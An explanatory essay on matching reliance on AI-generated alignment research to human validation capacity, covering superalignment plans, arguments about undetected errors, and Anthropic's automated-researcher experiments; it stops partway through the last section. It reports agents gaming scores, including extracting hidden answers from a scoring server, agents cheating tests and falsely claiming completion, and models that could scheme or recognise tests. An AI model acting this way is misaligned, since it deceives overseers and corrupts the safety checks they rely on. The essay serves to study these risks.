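# Limiting reliance on AI-generated alignment research to what can be checked

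## What it means to match reliance on AI research to the capacity to check it

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and of checking whether they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. A researcher would guess why a model lied or flattered its users, write code to test the guess, train a few models and examine the results. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, now do much of this work. Alignment research is automated when agents propose, run or interpret it with little human involvement.

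AI agents produce research results faster than anyone can confirm them. A developer about to train a new model therefore has a growing number of findings that might make the model safer, but has checked only some of them. It could use only the findings that people and trusted tests have confirmed, or slow the agents' research until the checking catches up. Either choice would delay the developer, and its competitors may continue without waiting.

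### Where the plan came from

The plan to hand alignment research to AI took its present shape in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They thought it very difficult to find an alignment solution that would work for AI of any ability. So they proposed the smaller goal of building a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and would then help align its successors.

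The plan depended heavily on their claim that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it". People would spend more and more of their effort reviewing what AI systems had produced. They had some evidence that AI could help with this reviewing, since human readers found 50% more flaws on average in a model's summaries when the model wrote critical comments on them. They also listed ways the plan could fail. An AI assistant's subtle biases might spread through everything it helped to evaluate, and the weakest model able to do useful alignment research might be too dangerous to use unless someone had aligned it first.

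In July 2023 OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. Its goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work and align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. In a podcast interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the host summarized the order of work as building a trustworthy alignment researcher first, then using it to solve the rest. OpenAI set a four-year deadline, ending in mid-2027, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. A footnote in the announcement defined success to include convincing the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved, so a correct method that nobody could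 confirm would not have counted.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. Half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One said nobody had ever settled how to count the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but its end is little evidence of whether the plan can work, since by these accounts it ran short of computing power long before it could build the AI researcher it was meant to build.

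The goal continued after the team ended. Leike moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and restated the goal in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) as a model that is as good as its developers at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it points out in *Research acceleration* (2026) that such a system could also do alignment research.

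### What agents do now

Leike reported that by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the research code in his field at Anthropic. It ran standard evaluations and training jobs mostly on its own, and did most of the reading of transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a test. It also carried out audits, in which one model tries to draw out bad behaviour from another by placing it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming someone. A separate model then grades the behaviour. In September OpenAI announced that its own agents could complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

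People at both companies still choose the problems and decide which results to believe, and work has begun to pile up at the second step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase, and that human code review had become a new bottleneck. Alignment results are harder to check than code, which is fairly easy because much of it either runs or fails.

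### A worked case: the deception method

Suppose a developer's AI agents report a new training method that reduces deception, so that a model under pressure less often says things it knows to be false. The agents provide a short paper, the code and a table of scores. The scores improved a lot on several deception tests and hardly changed on mathematics and general knowledge. The developer will start training its next model in a few weeks and must decide whether to use the method.

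The case resembles a real one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents invent training methods against deception and nine other failures. The agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, and the best ones also worked on a test the agents had never seen. But the researchers cautioned that such tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. They also did not examine whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks, which a developer building a leading model would do a great deal of.

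The agents' report looks complete because it has a paper, code and good scores. In some kinds of work, these would be almost enough to show success. If the aim is to make a program run faster, for example, timing it measures the aim directly. But a deception score measures only something close to the aim, so it can improve without the aim being met. The model may have become honest only in situations that resemble the tests, or it may have learned to recognise a test. The developer cannot find out by giving the model a chance to do serious harm and waiting to see whether it lies. Tests for particular failures exist, but Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study (2026) that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

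### Direct and delayed validation

Validation means confirming that a research result is true and that it holds where someone will use it. Some validation is direct, meaning that somebody inspects the work. For the deception method, a reviewer would look for gaps in the paper's argument, read the code to see that it does what the paper describes, check that no test questions had leaked into the training data, and rerun the training. A trusted check can do some of the inspection. This is a test, proof checker or AI reviewer whose reliability people have established independently of the work it checks. An AI reviewer that shares the blind spots of the agents that did the research would not qualify. Direct validation mainly takes effort, so a developer can speed it up with more reviewers, better tools or more computing power.

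The rest of the evidence is delayed, because it comes from things that happen after the result is in:

- *Prediction.* If the agents claim that the method will also work on a model ten times larger, somebody has to train the larger model.
- *Replication.* A separate team rebuilds the method from the paper alone and sees whether it gets the same effect.
- *Downstream use.* Other researchers build on the method, or customers use the model for months, and trouble either shows up or does not.

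Checking alignment research takes calendar time, and extra reviewers do little to shorten it. They cannot speed up a training run, and a fault that appears once in several weeks of operation will probably not appear on the first afternoon. Chen and colleagues expect that some of the harder alignment failures will emerge only while a model works on its own for days, and that observing them reliably may take many such runs. Agents can shorten some of the wait, for instance by running twenty replications in parallel, but they cannot report how a model behaved over six months of use until six months have passed.

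A developer cannot skip the delayed kind of check, because inspection mostly catches the mistakes that an inspector knows to look for. In April 2026 Anthropic published a method its agents had found for using a weak model to supervise a strong one. The method came close to the best possible score on the problem the researchers had set, but it did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This became clear only when someone tried it on them.

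### Capacity and reliance

Validation capacity is the number of results that humans and trusted checks can validate in a given time, at a stated standard. The definition must include the standard because anyone can raise the number by checking less carefully. For example, a team might be able to validate ten results a month if it reruns each one, or a hundred if it only reads the papers. If agents produce 150 results a month, the backlog grows by 140 a month at the stricter standard and by 50 at the looser one.

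Faster research also makes checking a larger share of a project's time. Favaro and Clark invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit the overall pace. A project might need eight weeks of research and two weeks of checking. If the research becomes ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks instead of ten, and no further speed-up in research can bring it below two. Skipping the check still saves two weeks, but that is now more than two thirds of the project's time instead of a fifth, so a manager with a deadline has a stronger incentive to skip it.

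An unchecked result can do harm once someone relies on it, meaning that a decision depends on the result being true. A developer can use a method without relying on it to work. For example, it could apply the deception method to its next model and keep every other safeguard unchanged, including the monitoring, the restricted access and the outside tests. If the method turned out to do nothing, the developer would have lost some computing time. (If the method did damage, say by teaching the model to hide its lies better, the loss would be larger, so even this cautious use relies on the method being harmless.) Or the developer could conclude that the model is now honest, trust its reports about its own work and cut back the monitoring, in which case a false result would leave the developer with weaker safeguards.

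People often rely on research in this second way when they make a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for the next model might cite the deception method alongside dozens of other findings. Somebody then has to combine these findings into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely the model is to be safe given all the evidence. If agents produced most of the findings and people validated only a few, the assessment can look much better supported than it is.

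### How fast the models change

The time available for checking depends on how soon the next model arrives, and AI is shortening that interval. Leike wrote in January 2026 that recursive self-improvement had begun, meaning that AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. When Anthropic described the process in June, AI had not yet reached its complete form, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people. In September, OpenAI admitted that it does not yet know how to reach that point safely (Fortune, 2026).

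The best outside estimate of the speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had unusual access to Anthropic. Its main finding, as Scripps News put it in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Readers can do little to check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain about how to interpret much of what was withheld.

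If each gain in speed helps to produce the next, the result could be a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability within months or less. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. She called the extrapolation naive, and it depends entirely on the compounding. But even a much milder speed-up would disrupt delayed validation. If it takes six months of use to learn whether the deception method held up in one model, and the developer starts training a new model every four months, the next model is already in training when the evidence arrives. If the developer starts a new model every month, the evidence is about a model six generations old.

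### What a limit can apply to

Some proposals for keeping AI-generated research within what can be checked would limit how much research agents produce. Others would limit how much of it people rely on, or how fast the underlying models improve. These last two approaches are both called pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development, or of reliance on AI-generated results, so that safety work can keep up.

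A limit on production would cap the number of agents at work or the number of results they may submit, so reviewers would have fewer papers and could read each one properly. But the developer would lose good findings along with bad ones, possibly including the deception method, and the cap would not make the remaining results more likely to be true. A developer with spare agents would often do better to have some of them replicate old results than to switch them off.

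A limit on reliance lets the agents produce as much research as they can but restricts how the developer may use it. The deception method would wait in a queue until it had passed the required checks. In the meantime, the developer could experiment with it but could not cite it in a safety case or relax a safeguard because of it. No research is lost this way, and a large backlog does little harm. The limit is a small burden if the developer can make its next model safe enough with methods it has already validated. Otherwise, the developer must either break the limit or postpone the model, so keeping the limit would slow development.

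A limit on the models themselves would delay the training or use of more capable systems. Of these limits, only this one gives delayed evidence time to arrive before the system it concerns is obsolete, but it is also the most expensive and the hardest for one company to adopt alone. In June 2026, some months before the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up. It warned in the same piece that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up.

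## Conceptual arguments that checking will fall behind, and the replies

A developer gives something up by limiting its reliance on AI research or slowing the models themselves, and this is worthwhile only if checking will fall behind. The most complete argument that it will comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer who automates alignment research could end up with convincing evidence that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

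Bowkis and colleagues picture a chain of models. Agent 1 and its human colleagues work out how to align Agent 2, then write an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 2 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim). If that probability is high enough, Agent 2 helps study Agent 3, and people do less of the work with each new model. This process could fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model, though the developer would at least know about the second failure. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and worry instead that the research will contain mistakes nobody notices, leaving the developer wrongly confident in the assessment. Their paper has no experiments of its own, so the argument rests on its premises.

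### Tasks without an answer key

Some research tasks have a clear test of success. For example, experts agree on whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Other tasks have no clear test, but people still judge them reliably. Almost everyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can say exactly how. Bowkis and colleagues focus on hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test and which people systematically misjudge. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that light was supposed to travel through, without good evidence. Asking more of them to review the idea would not have helped much, because they tended to share the same mistaken belief.

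Alignment research includes several tasks of this kind, such as deciding what a test result implies about a model's behaviour in use, how to combine many results into one judgement, and which lines of research deserve more effort. Research that makes models more capable has less of this problem, because developers can usually measure the ability they want. Even alignment tasks that look clear-cut involve judgement. For example, an agent that attacks a model to find its faults has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might bring them out, interpret an ambiguous transcript and decide how to present it.

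Leike has argued since 2022 that checking research is easier than producing it. He repeated this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, as one of his reasons for optimism. In a recorded talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he claimed that it holds for academic research, including alignment research. The discussion also turned up an exception outside research, which is that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is really your signature.

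Leike may well be right that checking is easier than producing for most research, but that doesn't guarantee that reviewers can keep up. If checking a result takes a tenth of the work of producing it, reviewers can keep up with agents that produce ten times as much as the reviewers could themselves, but not a hundred times as much. An easy check can also miss the same kind of mistake every time, and this is the kind of mistake Bowkis and colleagues have in mind.

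His more recent argument is narrower and, I think, better. In *Alignment is not solved* he admits that his team made little progress on hard tasks without clear tests, although its research on supervising AI concentrated on them for much of 2025. But he doubts that automating alignment research has to wait for that progress. He says researchers have already made many parts of the field measurable. For example, when a weak model supervises a strong one, they measure how far the training closes the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Where no measure exists, they could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it and revise it until it becomes hard to game. Decisions that depend on research taste take up only a small part of the team's time. And an automated researcher of roughly human ability would produce work that human researchers could read, since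 it is in their own field.

This answers much of the worry about day-to-day research, but it is weaker when somebody turns a measurement into a claim about safety. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the technical paper on the agents that invented methods against deception, cautions that its results cover only what public benchmarks or automated audits can measure and may not carry over to the open-ended research that Bowkis and colleagues describe. A reader commenting on Leike's essay adds that judgement is hard to inspect separately, because it enters whenever an agent decides what to plot or which odd pattern to mention, and nobody can double-check all of those decisions.

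### Why an agent's mistakes may be harder to spot

Human research is full of mistakes too, so the argument holds only if AI research is worse in some respect. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find.

The most basic argument is about optimisation pressure. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to produce work that reviewers accept, and the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

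Agents that share weights (the numbers set in training) and training data are also likely to make the same mistakes as each other, more so than a group of people. More research also means more undetected flaws. If one paper in ten has a serious flaw and reviewers catch 90% of the flaws, a hundred papers leave one undetected flaw and ten thousand leave a hundred, even if the extra workload does not make the reviewers careless. Finally, a method for aligning AI much smarter than people might depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

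The paper supports this with figures from developers' own reports in the spring of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Both companies have since released stronger models. More importantly, the developers caught these errors. The figures are good evidence that agents misreport work they cannot do, but little evidence of how often reviewers miss these misreports.

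The five reasons also differ in strength. More research means more undetected errors unless reviewers improve, and copies of one model very likely share some blind spots. Optimisation pressure depends on the training. An agent rewarded only when a separate team reproduces its result has less to gain from looking right. Alien mistakes might be easy to catch once somebody has seen one, since a simple program can search for revealing file names. Arguments beyond human understanding are a problem for later models, and Leike plans to build a trusted researcher before that point.

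All of these dangers would get worse if agents started designing the measures they try to improve, most of which people still design. A flaw in one measure would then affect every later study that optimises against it.

### Ten papers and one assumption

A developer can also go wrong by combining results that are individually correct. Suppose agents produce ten papers on whether the next model is safe. Each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe, so each favours "safe" by 3 to 1. Before reading them, the developer considers the two possibilities equally likely. If the papers are independent, the developer can multiply the odds:

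3 × 3 × … × 3 (ten times) = 3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1.

On this reckoning there is about one chance in 59,000 that the model is unsafe.

Now suppose that all ten papers assume that the model cannot tell a test from ordinary use. There is a 10% chance that this is false, and if it is, the papers would look just as good for an unsafe model as for a safe one. Call the probability of getting these ten results from a safe model *p*. An unsafe model would produce them with probability *p*/59,049 if the assumption holds and with probability *p* if it fails. The combined odds in favour of "safe" are therefore

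*p* ÷ (0.9 × *p*/59,049 + 0.1 × *p*) ≈ 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 to 1.

The chance that the model is unsafe is now about one in eleven. Nobody has made a mistake in any of the papers.

| Number of papers | Odds of "safe" if independent | Odds if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

After the fourth paper, more papers of the same kind add almost nothing, and even a thousand could not raise the odds above 10 to 1. But if somebody tested the assumption and cut the chance that it is false to 1%, the odds would rise to about 100 to 1. Alternatively, a single new 3-to-1 paper that did not depend on the assumption would raise the odds to 30 to 1. The ten good results should also make the developer more suspicious of the assumption. They raise the chance that it is false from 10% to about 18%, because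 ten good results are more likely if it is false.

Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example without numbers, in which ten papers all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. Some shared weaknesses are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique for examining a model's internals. Others are hidden, and a group of papers can be jointly dependent even if no two of them are. Which weaknesses the papers share can also change suddenly. For example, if the next model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

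A developer trying to match its reliance to its validation capacity could validate all ten papers to a high standard, one at a time, and still believe odds of 59,049 to 1, so somebody also has to check how the results fit together.

A sensible developer could protect itself by discounting AI-written papers. They are known to be unreliable and similar to each other, so a reader might give a thousand of them the weight of five. The agents' research would then be disappointing but not dangerous, since it would hardly change anyone's mind. This is a good reply when people know roughly what the papers have in common. But in the example, choosing the right discount requires noticing the shared assumption and estimating how likely it is to fail, and a manager with a launch date has a reason to underestimate that.

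Other remedies try to simplify the evidence. A developer could base its assessment on a few key papers, but it would then have to trust whoever picked them, possibly an agent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a tool from work on safety cases, the Bayesian belief network, which is a diagram of which pieces of evidence depend on which. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well a second agent can predict the original findings from them. People would then have less to read and fewer dependencies to trace.

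### When mistakes come to light

Science has recovered from many bad judgements because later work exposed them. For example, the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon the aether. This process works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology. Bowkis and colleagues think it could fail altogether in alignment, because an over-optimistic safety assessment may lead the developer to deploy a misaligned model before anyone discovers the mistake, and with a sufficiently capable model there might be no second attempt.

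The philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts alignment research with capabilities research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). If a flawed idea ruins a training run in capabilities research, the developer loses some money and tries again.

Yet alignment research now gets a good deal of safe feedback, because researchers can find and correct faults in models that could not do catastrophic damage. Leike reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates in 2025, and that his team fixed most of this before release. Later that year, some additional training data and rewards reduced one group of harmful behaviours to almost nothing, according to automated audits that he calls very imperfect. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning.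 The disagreement is about whether lessons from these models will apply to much more capable ones, and nobody can yet answer that from experience.

Carlsmith is reassured that other fields have the same problem. Agents that cheat on tests or flatter their users also hinder efforts to automate biology, business strategy and AI development itself. These faults should therefore slow the growth of capabilities too, and companies have a strong commercial reason to fix them. He also thinks experimental alignment research has unusual advantages as a science, because researchers can inspect a model's behaviour and internals and run experiments at the speed of computers, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow.

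Carlsmith sees two limits to this reassurance. The general solutions could arrive too late, because companies may automate AI research first and turn to biology only when models are already far more dangerous. And part of alignment research is what he calls conceptual, meaning that researchers can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy or forecasting the distant future. People have a much weaker record of agreeing in such fields than in physics. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a safe AI researcher of top human ability will not take major conceptual advances. But he considers the safety case for it partly conceptual, because somebody has to turn many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues agree with him about the safety case, though he is more hopeful than they are about the rest.

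### Trusting the tests or the researcher

A developer might hope to avoid judging the research by judging only its products. It would let agents invent any training methods they liked, train models with them and test the models. *Automation collapse*, an essay from 2024 that Bowkis's co-author Geoffrey Irving helped write, argues that this leaves people with as much safety work as before. It describes four levels of automation:

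1. People write the overall safety method, and AI fills in details that cannot make it unsafe.
2. AI invents the method, and people judge it by running experiments on the resulting models.
3. AI invents the method, and people also check the reasoning behind it.
4. People trust the AI to know when it is right and stop checking.

The title refers to what happens when people rely on experiments alone. Suppose the deception method is too complicated to understand, but the model trained with it passes every test. People would still need to explain why the tests would have caught a model that had learned to recognise them, and the explanation would have to cover the agents, the setting they work in and the tests. Once people have a convincing explanation, they have in effect written the safety method themselves and left AI to fill in the details, so the second level reduces to the first. A developer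 might reply that its agents do not optimise hard enough to fool the tests, but it would then have to explain why that amount of optimisation is harmless.

People can avoid the collapse by also checking the AI's reasoning, but this means evaluating new kinds of science. For example, an agent might try thousands of rewordings of an innocent request until one made a model misbehave, then report the model as misaligned. The wording might be so unlikely that the finding means little, but a reviewer would see this only if they knew how the agent found it.

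Readers of the essay pointed out that the necessary argument might sometimes be trivial, and that any experiment needs some reason to think it measures the right thing. The essay grants that the collapse is not a disaster, since such a scheme might still make research much faster. It also leaves open how the human work grows. People need a sound argument for each arrangement of agents and tests, not for each result. If a single argument covers ten thousand methods tested in the same way, the human effort per method is tiny. But a mistake in that argument affects all ten thousand, just as one false assumption affected the ten papers.

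Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it. Evaluating the process can similarly reduce how closely the output must be checked. You can judge a textbook on string theory by working through its claims or by asking who wrote and reviewed it. Most real judgements mix the two. A programmer's manager may be good enough to catch honest mistakes but not deliberately hidden ones, which is fine if there is good reason to think the programmer is honest. People usually have such reasons to trust their colleagues but fewer to trust an AI, so they may need to examine the AI's output more closely.

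To evaluate the process, researchers study how an AI's behaviour carries over from work they can check to work they cannot. They might train it on easy physics problems, test it on moderately hard ones, and use the results to estimate its performance on problems too hard for them to mark. They can also examine its internals for signs of deception. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this might work, but point out that if nobody can mark the hardest problems, nobody can confirm that the good performance continued. A proxy for honesty is also no more reliable than the honesty tests it is based on, and a scheming AI could behave well on everything it expected people to check.

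### Enlarging the capacity to check

AI can increase validation capacity. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, for instance by breaking a difficult question into smaller ones or having two AIs argue opposite sides of it. Nobody knows how much these methods can help. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the work divided into small pieces and AIs debating each one. But he notes that the immediate goal is only to evaluate research at the level of the best human experts.

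Bowkis and colleagues raise two problems with dividing a question into smaller ones. Some of the smaller questions will still call for judgement, such as how far an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model applies to the next real one. Dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. The harder problem is combining the answers, because existing methods mostly assume that this step is simple. In debate, for example, the answer follows logically from its parts. A safety assessment has to combine many probabilities that depend on each other, and none of these methods handles that well.

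Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch bugs and lucky results, but replication by copies of the same model doesn't test an assumption that all the copies share. In the example of the ten papers, replication might make each one worth 30 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, but the combined odds would still be 10 to 1.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers hold alignment research back more than a lack of intelligence does, and that useful automation depends on building the capacity of institutions. If so, more capable AI agents would mostly add to the backlog of work. The paper disputes the idea that alignment research is held back mainly by a lack of capable researchers and will therefore speed up as AI improves. Some forecasters have inferred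 from this idea that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6–12 months.

Carlsmith suggests a way around part of this problem. AI agents could keep working while people evaluate the results as they appear and intervene only when they find a problem. Human review would then no longer delay the research, but it would still delay reliance on the results if the developer refuses to depend on them until the review is finished. Institutions would therefore still matter at that point.

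### Deferring to AI

People who cannot check everything may eventually have to trust AI with some of the decisions. To be the better choice, this only has to be safer than continued oversight by people, who make mistakes and might end up approving thousands of results a day without understanding them. Handing over decisions would be an improvement if the AI were more trustworthy than the people it replaced and more capable in every way that mattered to the task.

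Capability is the easier condition to test. A developer could leave a year of research out of a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers it. Trust is harder to test, because good behaviour in tests has to continue through a task that may be far longer than any test. A developer might argue that the AI is not faking its good behaviour and that the tests can grow along with the task, or show that other agents would raise the alarm if one misbehaved. Closely monitored agents could even do years' worth of research on whether to defer, until more human-supervised work seemed unlikely to change the answer.

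If people cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, it is unclear how they could train an AI that can. One answer is to train the AI to revise its opinions as careful people do when they get new evidence, and to test this on questions with known answers. The AI could then think about the open questions for much longer than people can. This might work, but it again depends on good behaviour carrying over from questions people can check to questions they cannot.

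Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Its paper *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets a demanding standard for an AI whose work people would stop checking. The AI would have to do well on confusing, open-ended work with little or no feedback. It would not have to be perfect, because an AI that was good enough at the start might make its successors more trustworthy than itself. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but unsure how hard it is to achieve. It tentatively gives AIs that start well a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they have about a month's lead over other threats. It also warns that deferring in a hurry would be extremely risky, and that having more time for safety work first would be far better.

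### Which premises an experiment could settle

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers could measure now. To measure how badly people judge hard-to-supervise work, they need examples with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but other people cannot, or research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. Non-experts would then try to reach the right conclusions with AI help. Carlsmith has similar ideas, including planting subtle flaws in philosophical arguments and testing whether AI helps readers find the ones they had missed. If non-experts regularly got close to the experts' answers, the claim that checking must fall behind would be much weaker.

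Researchers can also test whether AI errors are harder to spot than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them. This would show which kinds of error escape review, although planted errors may differ from natural ones. A more direct test would give reviewers a mix of unlabeled human and AI papers, use replications to find the errors they missed, and compare the share of errors they caught in each group.

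The premise that agents make correlated mistakes may be the easiest to test. Suppose two agents each get 10% of research questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of the questions, but if both are wrong on 8%, the second agent's agreement adds little evidence that the first is right. Researchers could compare how often copies of one model make the same mistakes with how often models from different companies do, to learn how much a developer gains by using another company's model as a reviewer. A developer could also roughly test the claim about institutions by adopting a better model, keeping its staff and review rules the same, and seeing whether the number of validated results per month went up.

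Experiments on current models cannot settle whether their results will hold for much more capable ones. Before training each new model, a developer can write down how it expects the model to behave based on its safety research, then record which predictions fail. This provides some evidence, but whenever the developer has to decide about a new model, the record will cover only earlier ones.

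## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

Two experiments at Anthropic, from April and August 2026, show how checking works when agents do alignment research. In each one, human researchers picked a problem with a numerical score and let agents find ways to raise the score. The researchers then tried the winning methods on tests that the agents had not been optimising for, so we can see how much of the improvement carried over.

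### A strong model with a weak teacher

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model with only a less capable one as its teacher. The teacher stands in for people, and the student for a future AI that knows more than they do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, with a student about eight times the size of its teacher. On the main dataset, the student judged which of two chatbot replies was better. It learned from the teacher's judgements, which were often wrong. The researchers hid the correct answers from the agents.

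They scored each method by its performance gap recovered, or PGR. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the formula:

PGR = (student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's own performance, "student" is the strong model's performance after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance after learning from correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 75% right has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.75. A student that copies all of the teacher's answers, including the mistakes, has a PGR of 0.

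Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five more days and reached 0.97. In the example above, the researchers' student would get about 65% of the questions right and the agents' student just over 79%. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. People helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

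The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On a mathematics dataset, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On a coding dataset, where the student was supposed to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs instead. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Agents even extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing the prediction for one question, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score rose.

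Wen and colleagues patched the setup, but the agents found new ways around the patches. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that used these workarounds. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

Even when obtained without cheating, the score of 0.97 was less impressive than it looked, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and so could fit their methods to the final test. The researchers therefore tried two of the best methods on the mathematics and coding datasets, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The 0.47 was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding.

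They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training systems. Performance rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that the trial failed because of how they ran it. The method depends on the strong model's own judgment of which reply is better, and they tried only one simple way of asking for it. This single trial of one method is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail at scale, but the study has no production result showing that they work.

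Without the extra tests, a developer would have believed that agents had almost solved weak-to-strong supervision at low cost. It might also have used the second-ranked method for coding, where that method makes results worse.

Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have, though they don't say how many hours it took. This supports Leike's claim that checking research is easier than producing it. But people discovered that the runner-up failed on coding and that the gain vanished on Sonnet 4 by using new datasets and a new training run, not by reading more. Testing on questions from a different source, a more obvious safeguard, also missed some of the gaming. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited quirks in the data did well on the new questions too, presumably because those questions had the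 same quirks.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues gave agents the broader job of finding training methods against deception and nine other failures. The others included sycophancy (caving in to a user's opinion), leaking private information and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model.

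Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and checked that the method broke no rules, such as training on test questions. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agent could not rewrite its paper after seeing the score, so it could not invent a justification to fit the result.

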